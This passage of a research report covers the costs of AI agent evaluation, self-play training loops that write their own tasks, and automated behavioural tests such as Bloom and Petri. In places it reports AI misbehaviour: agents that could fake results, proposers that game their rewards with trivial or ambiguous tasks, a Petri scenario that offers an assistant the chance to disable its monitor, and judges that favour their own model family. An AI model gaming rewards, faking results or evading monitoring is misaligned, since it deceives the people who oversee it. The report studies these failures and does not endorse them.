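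Landesberg and Narayan recommend testing this with 50 to 200 trusted labels for each new set-up. In their experiment, the correction worked for three of the other four set-ups but overrated the unhelpful one by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also failed in a programming test where GPT-4o mini judged its own code. At the GPT-5 price, testing all five set-ups would add between $0.55 and $2.20 to the $4.05, reducing the saving from 14-fold to between nine-fold and 12-fold.

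## When automated evaluation is expensive too

A machine label costs a cent or less when the output already exists and a judge only has to read it. Testing an AI agent costs much more, because the agent has to attempt the task before anyone can grade the result, and one attempt may not be enough. The cost of one evaluation is roughly

cost = tasks × attempts per task × (cost of running the agent + cost of grading)

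### What one PaperBench evaluation costs

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce published machine-learning research. It uses 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference. The agent reads a paper and writes all the code for the paper's experiments, without using the authors' code. It has up to 12 hours and a computer with one graphics processor (GPU). The code then runs again on a fresh machine, so that the graders can tell real results from numbers the agent typed in. A judge model then grades the work against a detailed rubric.

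Running OpenAI's o1 model on one paper for 12 hours cost about $400, and grading the attempt with the smaller o3-mini cost $66.

| | One paper | All 20 papers | Three attempts at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | $400 | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| Grading | $66 | $1,320 | $3,960 |
| Total | $466 | $9,320 | $27,960 |

These figures exclude the cost of the GPU. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) prices that kind of GPU at $1.50 an hour, which would add $360 for 20 attempts, and estimates the cost of the whole evaluation at about $9,500. In their main experiment, Starace and colleagues ran each model three times on every paper.

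Automated grading is expensive here because the 20 rubrics contain 8,316 criteria, or about 416 per paper. The judge assesses each criterion separately, using the paper and the relevant files. It reads about 50 million tokens per attempt and writes two million. By comparison, labelling a pair of Reddit summaries took fewer than 2,000 tokens.

In early trials, human graders needed tens of hours for each attempt. Starace and colleagues used the low end of that range in their cost comparison, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour, or $1,200. The o3-mini judge was still 18 times cheaper.

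To measure the judge's accuracy, they graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared the results using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the criteria the judge marked as met that were actually met. Recall is the share of the criteria actually met that the judge marked as met.

| Grader | F1 | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
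| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |
| Human expert | 1 (assumed) | $1,200 (assumed) |

Using o1 as the judge would cost over 12 times as much as using o3-mini and raise F1 by only 0.01. The team assumed a human score of 1 by treating the hand grading as correct, so the comparison ignores any disagreement between experts.

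With human graders, the evaluation would cost $32,000, and grading would account for three-quarters of that. With o3-mini as the judge, grading is 14% of a smaller total, so even a free and perfect judge would save only another $1,320. Most of the remaining cost comes from running the agent.

OpenAI also released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades the code without running it. Starace and colleagues expected attempts to take half as long, and grading costs fell to $10 per paper, bringing the total to about $4,200. But o1's scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48. The cheaper version is therefore a poor substitute for the full one, because its scores account for less than a quarter of the variation in the full scores.

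Running all 20 attempts in parallel shortens the wait to at most 12 hours but doesn't reduce the cost. Testing after every round of the earlier 50-round training example could therefore add as much as 25 days.

### Paying for repeated runs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project based at Princeton University, compares agents on coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each.

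Costs varied widely around that average. One evaluation cost an average of $13 on ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, and more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites. The team left Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 out of the web test because running it would have cost about $20,000.

The cost also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and controls how it works. On the web test, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while GPT-5 with another cost $171 and completed 42%.

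Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one run of most combinations, so they couldn't estimate how much luck had affected the scores. If an agent has a probability p of solving each task, the random error in its score is

standard error = √(average of p × (1 − p) ÷ (n × k))

where n is the number of tasks and k is the number of attempts at each. With 50 tasks, one attempt each and a 50% chance of success every time, the standard error is about seven percentage points. Eight attempts at each task reduce it to 2.5 points. Eight times the money therefore makes the error only 2.8 times smaller. The formula also covers only luck on those 50 tasks, and a different set of 50 might be easier or harder.

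Hugging Face calculates that running everything in the HAL study eight times would cost about $320,000. Running PaperBench eight times would cost about $75,000 for a single agent.

Repeated runs can also show whether an agent is dependable, which an average score doesn't reveal. Hugging Face cites an example from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench in which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. If each run of every task had an independent 60% chance of success, the second figure would be under 2%. The agent must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally, and a company choosing an agent to handle refunds would want to know which tasks it solves reliably.

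Running a faulty test more times can't correct it. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard a set of results they had paid for because the scaffold's instructions contained examples from the test.

### How far tests can be shortened

Evaluators can save money by running fewer tasks. This works very well for static tests, in which a model answers a fixed list of questions. HELM, a large set of such tests from Stanford University, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models in 2022. Hugging Face describes later research that cut the computation by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. Another project reduced the MMLU test from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%.

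Such large cuts are possible because many questions do little to separate models. If nearly every model gets a question right, or nearly every model gets it wrong, the answer adds little information. In a standard statistical model of testing, the information from one question is

information = p × (1 − p)

Here p is the chance of a correct answer. The information is greatest when p is 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%.

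In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) shortened eight agent benchmarks by keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which would cut the cost of running a benchmark by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.3 if every task cost the same. Hugging Face gives the range as 2 to 3.5.

The shortened tests ranked agents in much the same order as the full ones. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 for an identical order, averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87. Random selections of the same size sometimes did as well, but the worst had a correlation of 0.54. Predictions of the full scores were less reliable than the rankings, especially for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds.

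Agent tests are harder to shorten partly because they are already short. A static test may have thousands of questions, but HAL's version of SWE-bench Verified has 50 tasks, of which Ndzomga kept 21. Each remaining task still requires a full attempt with many steps. Ndzomga's method also needs the results of at least five to ten agents on the full test, and it fails if too few tasks are of medium difficulty. In SciCode, a test of scientific programming, only four of the 65 tasks were in that range.

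Some tests can hardly be shortened. Testing a new model design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, requires training it from scratch on 16 datasets with five settings each. One training run takes 12 hours on an advanced GPU, so the full test takes 960 hours and costs about $2,400, or 80 times as much as training the model once.

### Longer tasks need larger budgets

Evaluators can also save money by stopping each attempt early, but this can hide what a model is able to do. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested leading models with much larger computing budgets than usual. The institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that, across 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks, agents needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens for a task that would take a skilled person ten times as long.

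A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. About 8% of AISI's short cybersecurity exercises were solved only when agents could use at least 10 million tokens. No model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it could use at least 30 million tokens.

The token budget also changes the main result. AISI estimated how long a cybersecurity task, measured in human working time, the best models can complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

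At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, each attempt would cost at most $12.50 with the smaller budget and $250 with the larger one. Attempting each of 78 tasks once would cost up to $975 with the smaller budget and $19,500 with the larger. An attempt can end early if the agent succeeds, but an agent that keeps failing may use its whole budget, so the tasks a model cannot do can cost the most.

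The gains from more computing were largest in areas such as programming, where agents can check their own work and try again. But on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

These results also limit what Ndzomga's method can be used for. It removes the tasks that few agents have solved, which are likely to include many of the longest. The remaining tasks are enough to rank agents, but a government that wants to know whether a model can carry out a 20-hour attack has to test it on tasks of that length.

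### Why spending rises while prices fall

The price of AI is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004.

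In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a slower fall in prices, about five- to ten-fold a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. Their evidence was much weaker for software engineering than for science and mathematics questions. They estimated that software engineering prices fell 4.7-fold a year, but the 90% confidence interval ran from a rise of nearly 50% a year to a 32-fold fall.

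If these rates applied to PaperBench, the cost of running an agent that matches o1's score would have fallen from $8,000 in spring 2025 to between $170 and $700 after 18 months. This is a rough estimate because both studies rely mainly on question tests and puzzles, not day-long agent tasks.

However, evaluators usually want to know what the newest models can do rather than measure the same ability again, and the newest models are often larger or reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on a test rose three- to 18-fold a year. They explain that if prices fall ten-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing, the total cost still rises ten-fold. Across all the models in their data, the average cost of a test stayed level or increased.

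Evaluators also replace tests that models have mastered with harder ones, which take longer to attempt. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, as in AISI's comparison, multiplies the maximum cost by 20. If prices fell 13-fold a year, it would take about 14 months to offset that increase alone.

Falling prices probably reduce the cost of grading more than the cost of running the agent. An evaluator can keep using a judge of the same accuracy as it gets cheaper, as long as the work doesn't become harder to grade, but has to run the new agent in order to test it.

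### Who can afford independent evaluation

For a company that spends $50 million to $100 million on training a model, a $9,500 test adds less than 0.02% to the cost, and even $320,000 adds less than 1%. The same sums can exceed a university group's entire budget for a study. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three attempts at each paper, would cost about $168,000 at the 2025 prices.

A small group could still afford to run one agent once on seven of the HAL benchmarks, for which the median costs that Ndzomga lists add up to about $800. Eight runs would cost over $6,000, and the most expensive models cost far more than the median. One run on GAIA, a test of general assistance, cost $2,829.

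Larger independent evaluations need outside support. HAL received grants from Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, funding from Princeton, and free credits from OpenAI for testing OpenAI's models. Anthropic's highest standard spending limit was $5,000 a month, so larger evaluations of its models needed special approval. A developer could keep its models out of an expensive independent test by refusing credits or a higher limit, though this doesn't mean that HAL's results were biased.

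Governments can pay for their own tests, as Britain does through AISI. Private companies such as Artificial Analysis also test many models, but Gundlach and colleagues note that these companies publish only some of their data.

Evaluators could save money by sharing full records of their runs, so that others don't have to repeat them. Hugging Face, which hosts a collection of such records, argues that wide reuse would save more than every method of shortening tests combined, but it gives no calculation. Ndzomga's study is an example of what sharing makes possible, because it relied on task-by-task results that HAL and another leaderboard had published. Somebody still has to pay for the first run of a newly released model, since it has no records to reuse.

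## Systems that write their own training tasks

Automatic judges reduce the number of human judgements needed, but people still write most of the tasks, answer keys and rubrics. Some researchers have tried to automate this step too, by having a model write its own training tasks.

### The argument for removing people

The argument is older than language models. Sutton's *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) proposed that an AI system can gain and keep knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". Otherwise, people have to find and correct its errors, and the system can't grow beyond what they can monitor.

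The main example used by Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, was chess. Many early chess programs relied on hand-written rules about which moves to make in which positions. As programmers added rules, the rules interacted in unexpected ways and needed constant repair. Programs that searched through possible continuations overtook the rule-based ones because they could test for themselves whether a move led to a good position. Even IBM's Deep Blue could check only part of its knowledge, since people had tuned the formula it used to score positions. In a companion essay, Sutton acknowledged that such checking is hard. Writing "there is a book on the table" is easy, but even a partial check involves the sight and feel of picking the book up.

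Silver and Sutton (2025) also argue, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that a system trained on human ratings is limited by the raters' judgement. Experts usually rate a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, and a system trained on those ratings can't discover a better strategy that the experts fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure the results of an action. A health assistant could learn from its user's sleep and resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results.

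Silver and Sutton would keep some human feedback. They count a person's report that a cake was tasty as a grounded reward because that person ate it, whereas an expert who approves the recipe only predicts the result. They also suggest that users report their satisfaction so that the system can adjust which measurements it rewards.

The ceiling depends on what raters can recognise, which is often more than they can do or specify, as with the simulated robot's backflips. Measured results can also mislead. An assistant rewarded for lowering its user's resting heart rate might learn to recommend drugs that slow the heart, so people still have to choose the measurements and notice when they mislead.

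### From judging answers to writing questions

An earlier step was to let a model judge its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had one model write several responses to each prompt, score them and train on the resulting preferences. The updated model then wrote and scored the next set. Chen and colleagues call this the first widely noted training loop in which both the answers and the reward signal could improve. But the same parameters produce the answers and the scores, so the model tends to give its own mistakes high scores. The survey cites research showing that rewards based on a model's confidence favour its most confident mistakes.

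Newer systems also write the tasks. They have two roles, often played by one model with two different prompts. A typical round has five steps:

1. The proposer writes a batch of tasks.
2. The system works out an answer to each task.
3. A filter discards unsuitable tasks.
4. The solver attempts the remaining tasks and earns a reward for each attempt that matches the answer.
5. Training updates both roles. The proposer's reward depends on how difficult the solver found its tasks.

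AlphaZero also learnt by playing against itself, but the rules of chess determine the winner. A model that invents its own questions needs another source of correct answers.

Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a code executor, a program that runs other programs. The proposer writes a short program and an input. The executor runs the program, rejects it if it fails and otherwise records the output. Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and removes any result above 10, so the input 2, 7, 4 gives 4, 8. The solver might have to predict that output, find an input that produces it, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. The executor can check the answer in each case. If the task is to find an input, the list 2, 4 is also correct because it gives the same output.

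R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced later in 2025, writes mathematics questions in ordinary language, so an executor can't run them. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. The solver then earns a reward whenever its answer matches that key. Of the two systems, only Absolute Zero checks its answers as Sutton's principle requires.

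Li, He and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found in *R-Diverse* that R-Zero improved mathematics scores more than Absolute Zero did. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, averaged 42.6 on seven mathematics tests before training, 46.4 after training with Absolute Zero and 49.1 after three rounds of R-Zero. This doesn't show that voting is better than running code, because R-Zero trained the model on mathematics and Absolute Zero trained it on programming.

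### Why proposers aim for middling difficulty

Both systems reward the proposer for tasks that the solver gets right only some of the time, because the solver learns nothing from a task if its attempts all succeed or all fail.

If a share p of the solver's attempts succeed, the proposer's reward in Absolute Zero is

reward = 1 − p if p is above 0, and 0 if p is 0

In R-Zero it is

reward = the smaller of s and (1 − s) − penalty for repetition

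Here s is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. The penalty grows with the number of similarly worded questions in the same batch.

Absolute Zero's formula seems to favour the hardest tasks that can be solved at all, since a success rate of 1% would earn 0.99. But the system estimates p from a few attempts, and the solver will usually fail all of them on such a hard task, which earns the proposer nothing. With n attempts, the average reward is

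(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, this is highest when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time. R-Zero's reward is highest when half the answers agree.

| Value of p or s | Absolute Zero: average reward with eight attempts | R-Zero: reward before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

R-Zero's reward formula can't distinguish a hard question from an ambiguous one. If a question leaves out a necessary detail, the solver may fill it in two different ways and split its answers evenly, which earns the proposer the highest possible reward.

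### How majority voting can teach errors

Suppose the solver gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and various other answers the remaining 20%. Taking more samples then makes the wrong answer more likely to outvote the right one. With 16 samples, it gets more votes about two-thirds of the time, if ties count as half. This rises to about 82% with 64 samples and 96% with 256, and with 1,000 the wrong answer almost always wins.

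Training then makes the wrong answer more common. Suppose seven of 16 samples give it, six give the right answer and three give others. Under group relative policy optimization, the seven wrong samples each get an advantage of about +1.13, and the other nine, including the six right ones, each get about −0.88. The wrong answer is then likely to win the next vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and finds that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. This is a serious problem for a system whose proposer is meant to write harder questions as the solver improves.

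Narrow wins have the strongest effect on each sample. If a share f of the samples match the winning answer, each of them gets an advantage of

√((1 − f) ÷ f)

When a solver is rewarded for matching its own most common answer, and rewards are normalized within each group of samples, the advantage given to that answer is 0.33 if 90% of samples agree but 2 if only 20% do. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore recommends giving no positive reward unless one answer is clearly ahead. That avoids some errors, but a solver can also be wrong nearly every time, in which case the answer that is clearly ahead may be wrong.

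Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, proved how far extra votes can help on questions with two possible answers. If the solver is right more than half the time, the chance of a wrong majority is at most

e^(−2mγ²)

where m is the number of samples and γ is the gap between the solver's success rate and 50%. If the solver is wrong more than half the time, the same quantity limits the chance of a right majority, so more votes bring the error rate closer to 100%. The solver generally can't tell which situation it is in without outside information, because a large wrong majority looks the same as a large right one.

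Voting can still help at first, since it also strengthens right answers that are already the most common. For example, if a solver is right 55% of the time on a fixed set of questions, but its most common answer is right on 70% of them, training on the votes could raise its accuracy on that set to about 70%. By then, further training on the votes would help little, and the solver would give wrong answers more consistently on the other 30%.

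### What happens over many rounds

R-Zero's early gains on the smaller Qwen model had almost disappeared by the fifth round. Li and colleagues built R-Diverse to prevent this decline and compared the mathematics averages:

| Model | Before training | R-Zero, three rounds | R-Zero, five rounds | R-Diverse, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 56.5 |

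They blamed repetition. A separate model, GPT-4o, compared R-Zero's new questions with similar ones from earlier rounds and judged 71% to be duplicates at first and 84% later. R-Zero's penalty for repetition missed these because it compared only the wording of questions within one batch. Questions with different wording can require the same equations, as with a puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels.

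R-Diverse keeps a memory of earlier questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. Another model turns each question into a short Python program that would solve it, and the system measures how similar the programs are, so that it compares methods instead of wording. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training set, so that the solver doesn't lose earlier skills. With these changes, the share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%. Removing the memory lowered the smaller model's final average by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of programs lowered it by 2.1.

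Five rounds may have been too few to see R-Diverse decline. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six methods for 15 rounds, including Absolute Zero, R-Zero and R-Diverse. Accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell with all six. They also examined a basic version of the loop more closely. Its accuracy on 500 unseen problems peaked at 43.0% in round four and had fallen to 28.9% by round 15. The share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, so the model was losing abilities as well as becoming less consistent.

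The same team looked for a warning sign that needs no answer key. After each round, they trained a very small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measured how badly it predicted the next round's text:

learnable information gain = average surprise at the new round's text − average surprise at the previous round's text

Surprise is −log(probability) per token. A gain near zero means the new text contains little that the previous round's text did not. In all six methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that level gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without the rule. This was within one percentage point of the accuracy from choosing the best round in hindsight.

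The measure detects repetition but not error, because new nonsense would also be hard for a small model to predict. A developer could use it to decide when to stop but would need another way to check that the new material was correct.

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) define learnable information differently, as the reusable structure that a model of a given size can extract from data. Trivial tasks contain little structure, and a small model can't use the structure in very hard ones. In their small experiments with Absolute Zero's kinds of task, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply from round to round instead of growing. They also point out that Absolute Zero's proposer tended to write programs that return their input unchanged. A solver would always get these right, so the reward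 formula should have discouraged them.

They recommend adding new documents or other outside material to the loop as a basis for tasks, and enlarging the model as the tasks become richer. Their experiments did not test whether either change would prevent a decline.

### Collapse with a reliable checker

Collapse can have causes other than bad answer keys and repetitive questions. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 on existing competitive-programming problems and used a program to grade every solution. In one long run, the share of first attempts that passed rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 training steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. Shorter runs with different random starting points showed the same rise and fall, as did a smaller model.

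The tasks and the grader stayed the same throughout, so the training itself must have caused the collapse. According to Lin, training first strengthens useful skills the model already has, then narrows the model to a few patterns that happened to earn rewards. Penalties for moving too far from the starting model did not prevent the collapse.

Lin also tested remedies in chains of ten short training runs, each starting from a model that the previous run produced. The basic algorithm finished with an average pass rate of 11.8%. Group relative policy optimization finished with 20.7%, but still lost about 17 percentage points between the peak and the end of a typical run. Returning to the best saved version after each run and shortening the next one raised the basic algorithm's result to 22.2%. A developer using this remedy has to keep measuring the model while it trains.

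### Filtering the tasks

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested which parts of a training loop need an outside check when a model writes its own tasks. A proposer wrote Python programs and a solver predicted their outputs. Both were based on Qwen3-4B-Base. A filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. The solver's reward was based either on the output from running the program or on agreement among its own 16 attempts. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the program's actual output or the output the proposer had claimed.

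Before training, the model predicted about 14% of outputs correctly. The results after training were:

| Source of proposer's reward | Source of solver's reward | Accuracy with filter | Accuracy without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | Executor | 71% | 0.2% |
| Executor | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% |
| Proposer's claim | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% |
| Proposer's claim | Executor | not tested | 0.6% |

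The survey by Chen and colleagues cites this study as evidence that training collapses when either the filter or the outside reward fails. In the Python results, however, the filter kept training stable with every reward that Pu and colleagues tested alongside it, and no reward kept training stable without it.

Without the filter, the agreement reward failed because the solver could earn the full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. Within about 200 steps, its attempts agreed almost completely and were almost always wrong. The executor's reward failed because the proposer began to write programs whose output varied between runs or depended on how the computer displayed a decimal, which made the recorded answers partly arbitrary.

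A second experiment supports this explanation. It repeated the test in a tiny programming language in which every valid expression gives exactly one whole number, so no task could be ambiguous. Without the filter, solvers rewarded by the executor stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%, while those rewarded for agreement fell to 38% or 18%. This difference came from the source of the solver's reward.

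The filter ran every program, so even the solver rewarded for agreement benefited from an outside check. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can safely grade itself if its tasks are good. R-Zero has no such check for questions in ordinary language. Li and colleagues describe a typical filter that keeps questions on which between 30% and 80% of answers agree. This kind of filter measures apparent difficulty and would let many ambiguous questions through.

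The filter also has to be strict. Pu and colleagues let in a growing share of the programs that should have failed, while rewarding the solver for agreement:

| Share of faulty programs let in | Accuracy at predicting outputs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

When the leak rose from zero to 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on the training tasks widened from 0.16 to 0.44, but its test accuracy barely changed. With a 40% leak, the solver's average score across several kinds of test was still slightly above its starting value, which hid the collapse.

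By the earlier formula, a filter that admits every good program and 40% of bad ones has a J of 0.6. Training on a fixed set of tasks can often tolerate random errors of that size. A system that writes its own tasks tolerates them less well, because bad tasks also influence what the proposer writes next.

Strict filtering prevented collapse but not stagnation. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs were new, valid and of suitable difficulty, as required to enter the training set. Progress slowed after about 160 steps, when the solver was mostly training on old tasks, and had stopped by about step 440. Loosening the filter slightly after 150 steps made the result worse.

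### Model collapse

Model collapse, a related problem that Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, can occur even without a proposer or a reward. It can happen when developers train each new model on text from the previous one. Each model learns from a limited sample of the previous model's text, so rare material gradually disappears and errors build up.

For example, suppose a model uses an unusual method of proof in 1% of its answers, and its successor learns from 100 of those answers. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 uses the method. In that case, the successor will have no example of it to copy, and neither will later generations unless someone supplies new data.

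Verification adds information that the model did not have. If a model is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, then 93% of the accepted answers are right. The next model therefore learns from better data than the first could produce alone. But a model that checks its own work tends to accept the mistakes it already makes.

A verifier can reject bad answers but can't restore good ones that the model has stopped producing. Lin's runs collapsed even with a real grader. In the 15-round experiment, where the solver learnt from its own votes, the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from a peak of 2.6 to 1.4. Developers therefore need to protect variety as well as correctness, for example by keeping older or human-written examples in the training set.

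### How a little human data helps

In December 2025 Yu, Liang and colleagues described R-Few in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*. The proposer sees a few human-written examples before writing new questions, which keeps it from drifting too far from useful subjects. The solver practises on a mix of human-written and generated questions of suitable difficulty, so some of its rewards depend on trusted answers. With an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, R-Few scored about three points higher than R-Zero in mathematics. It roughly matched a model trained on 20 times as much human data.

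New material can also restart a stalled loop. When their information measure approached zero, the researchers who ran the 15-round experiment added outside examples similar to the questions the solver was getting wrong. This raised their method's average mathematics score from 53.6 to 55.7. Choosing examples for novelty alone worked less well, because the solver could already answer some of the unfamiliar ones.

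Silver and Sutton give a much larger example in AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learnt to write formal proofs. It started with about 100,000 proofs that people had written over many years, then generated 100 million more, each of which had to satisfy a proof checker.

Systems described as using "zero data" use no human-written tasks or answers in the later stage of training, but they still depend on people. Their base models learnt from human text, and the Python experiments began with 32 example tasks.

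### Evidence from small models

Most of these experiments used open models with three to eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Larger models' majority answers should be wrong less often on the same questions, and R-Zero's eight-billion-parameter version lost only 1.6 points between rounds three and five, while the smaller one lost 6.2. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and a proposer paired with a stronger solver will also write harder questions, on which majority answers are wrong more often.

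The tests also cover a narrow range of work, mainly mathematics and short programs. AlphaProof shows that self-made practice can work at a large scale with a formal checker, but it doesn't show that a large model could safely vote on its own answers to questions about medicine or business. Laboratories may have tried this, but as Chen and colleagues point out, outsiders see only what companies choose to publish about their most advanced self-improvement work.

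## Systems that write and grade their own tests

Researchers measured each round of self-made training on problems with known answers, so they could see that it was failing. Some developers now have models write the tests too. The models invent cases, filter out bad ones, write the scoring rule and grade the results. They mostly do this for qualities with no answer key, such as flattery or deception, and for new products with no established test.

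### From a description to a set of tests

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe an Anthropic tool that measures how often a model behaves in a particular way. A researcher describes the behaviour and can add example conversations. Language models then do the rest in four stages:

1. A model works out from the description how the behaviour might appear.
2. It writes detailed scenarios that could provoke the behaviour.
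3. It plays out each scenario with the model under test, making up the user's messages and the results of any tools.
4. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour.

One of the behaviours is "delusional sycophancy". A simulated user might claim to talk to a pet by telepathy, and a model that played along would score high for this behaviour. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. The judge also rates each conversation for realism and validity, so researchers can filter out poor ones.

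Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behaviour, or 19,200 conversations in all. Designing and generating the tests took a few days. The team did not measure how long the same work would take by hand, so the exact time saved is unknown.

To check the judge, the team scored 40 conversations themselves. The rank correlation with their scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so few conversations, the true figure for Opus could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. The team had also improved the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, so agreement may be lower for a new behaviour.

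In another check, which required no human grading, the team instructed models to show ten odd traits and hid those instructions from the judge. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten traits. It failed on self-promotion because the ordinary model already promoted itself about as much. But the result could depend on which model ran the conversations. For one trait, growing steadily more cheerful, the altered and ordinary models differed by about six points when most models ran the conversations, but by only one point when GPT-5 did.

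Opus 4.1 wrote, ran and graded a test of whether four Claude models, including itself, favour their own work. Its ranking matched that of an earlier Anthropic test whose format it had copied. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased throughout, but the order of the other three changed with how much the evaluator reasoned.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool for finding unexpected behaviour across many situations. An "auditor" model follows a short written instruction. In one test, it plays a hospital administrator and gives an AI assistant the chance to switch off the system that monitors its recommendations. The auditor can rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 qualities. Anthropic used similar auditors in its published assessments of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI used an early version of Petri to test Sonnet 4.5.

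In the one direct comparison Anthropic gives, an experiment on whether models rely on their written reasoning took more than an afternoon to build by hand and about 15 minutes to rebuild with Petri a few months later. Part of that saving probably came from already knowing the design. Anthropic also reports that when one judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, but it gives no figure for agreement with people. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did, which suggests that judges may favour models from their own family in safety tests too.

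### Learning a scoring rule from a few ratings

Bloom and Petri start from a researcher's description, while *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from human ratings, such as users' thumbs up or down, which do not explain why an output was good. A model proposes 17 ways to score outputs, and the system adds the most relevant measures from a library of 48 existing ones. A statistical method called partial least squares then finds the weighted combination that best predicts the ratings. The method suits this task because there may be almost as many measures as ratings, and many measures overlap.

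The team compared the results with human ratings on five tasks, using Kendall's τ. With the open model Qwen3-32B as judge, the figures were:

| Task | Ordinary judge model | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Product descriptions | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Code suggestions | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Travel plans | 0.28 | 0.37 |

These correlations are modest, and with GPT-4o-mini as judge the correlation for travel plans fell to −0.03, no better than chance. The reduction in labels is more impressive. Ryan and colleagues found that about 80 ratings were enough, whereas a reward model typically needs thousands. If each rating takes a minute, 80 ratings take 80 minutes and 5,000 take about 83 hours.

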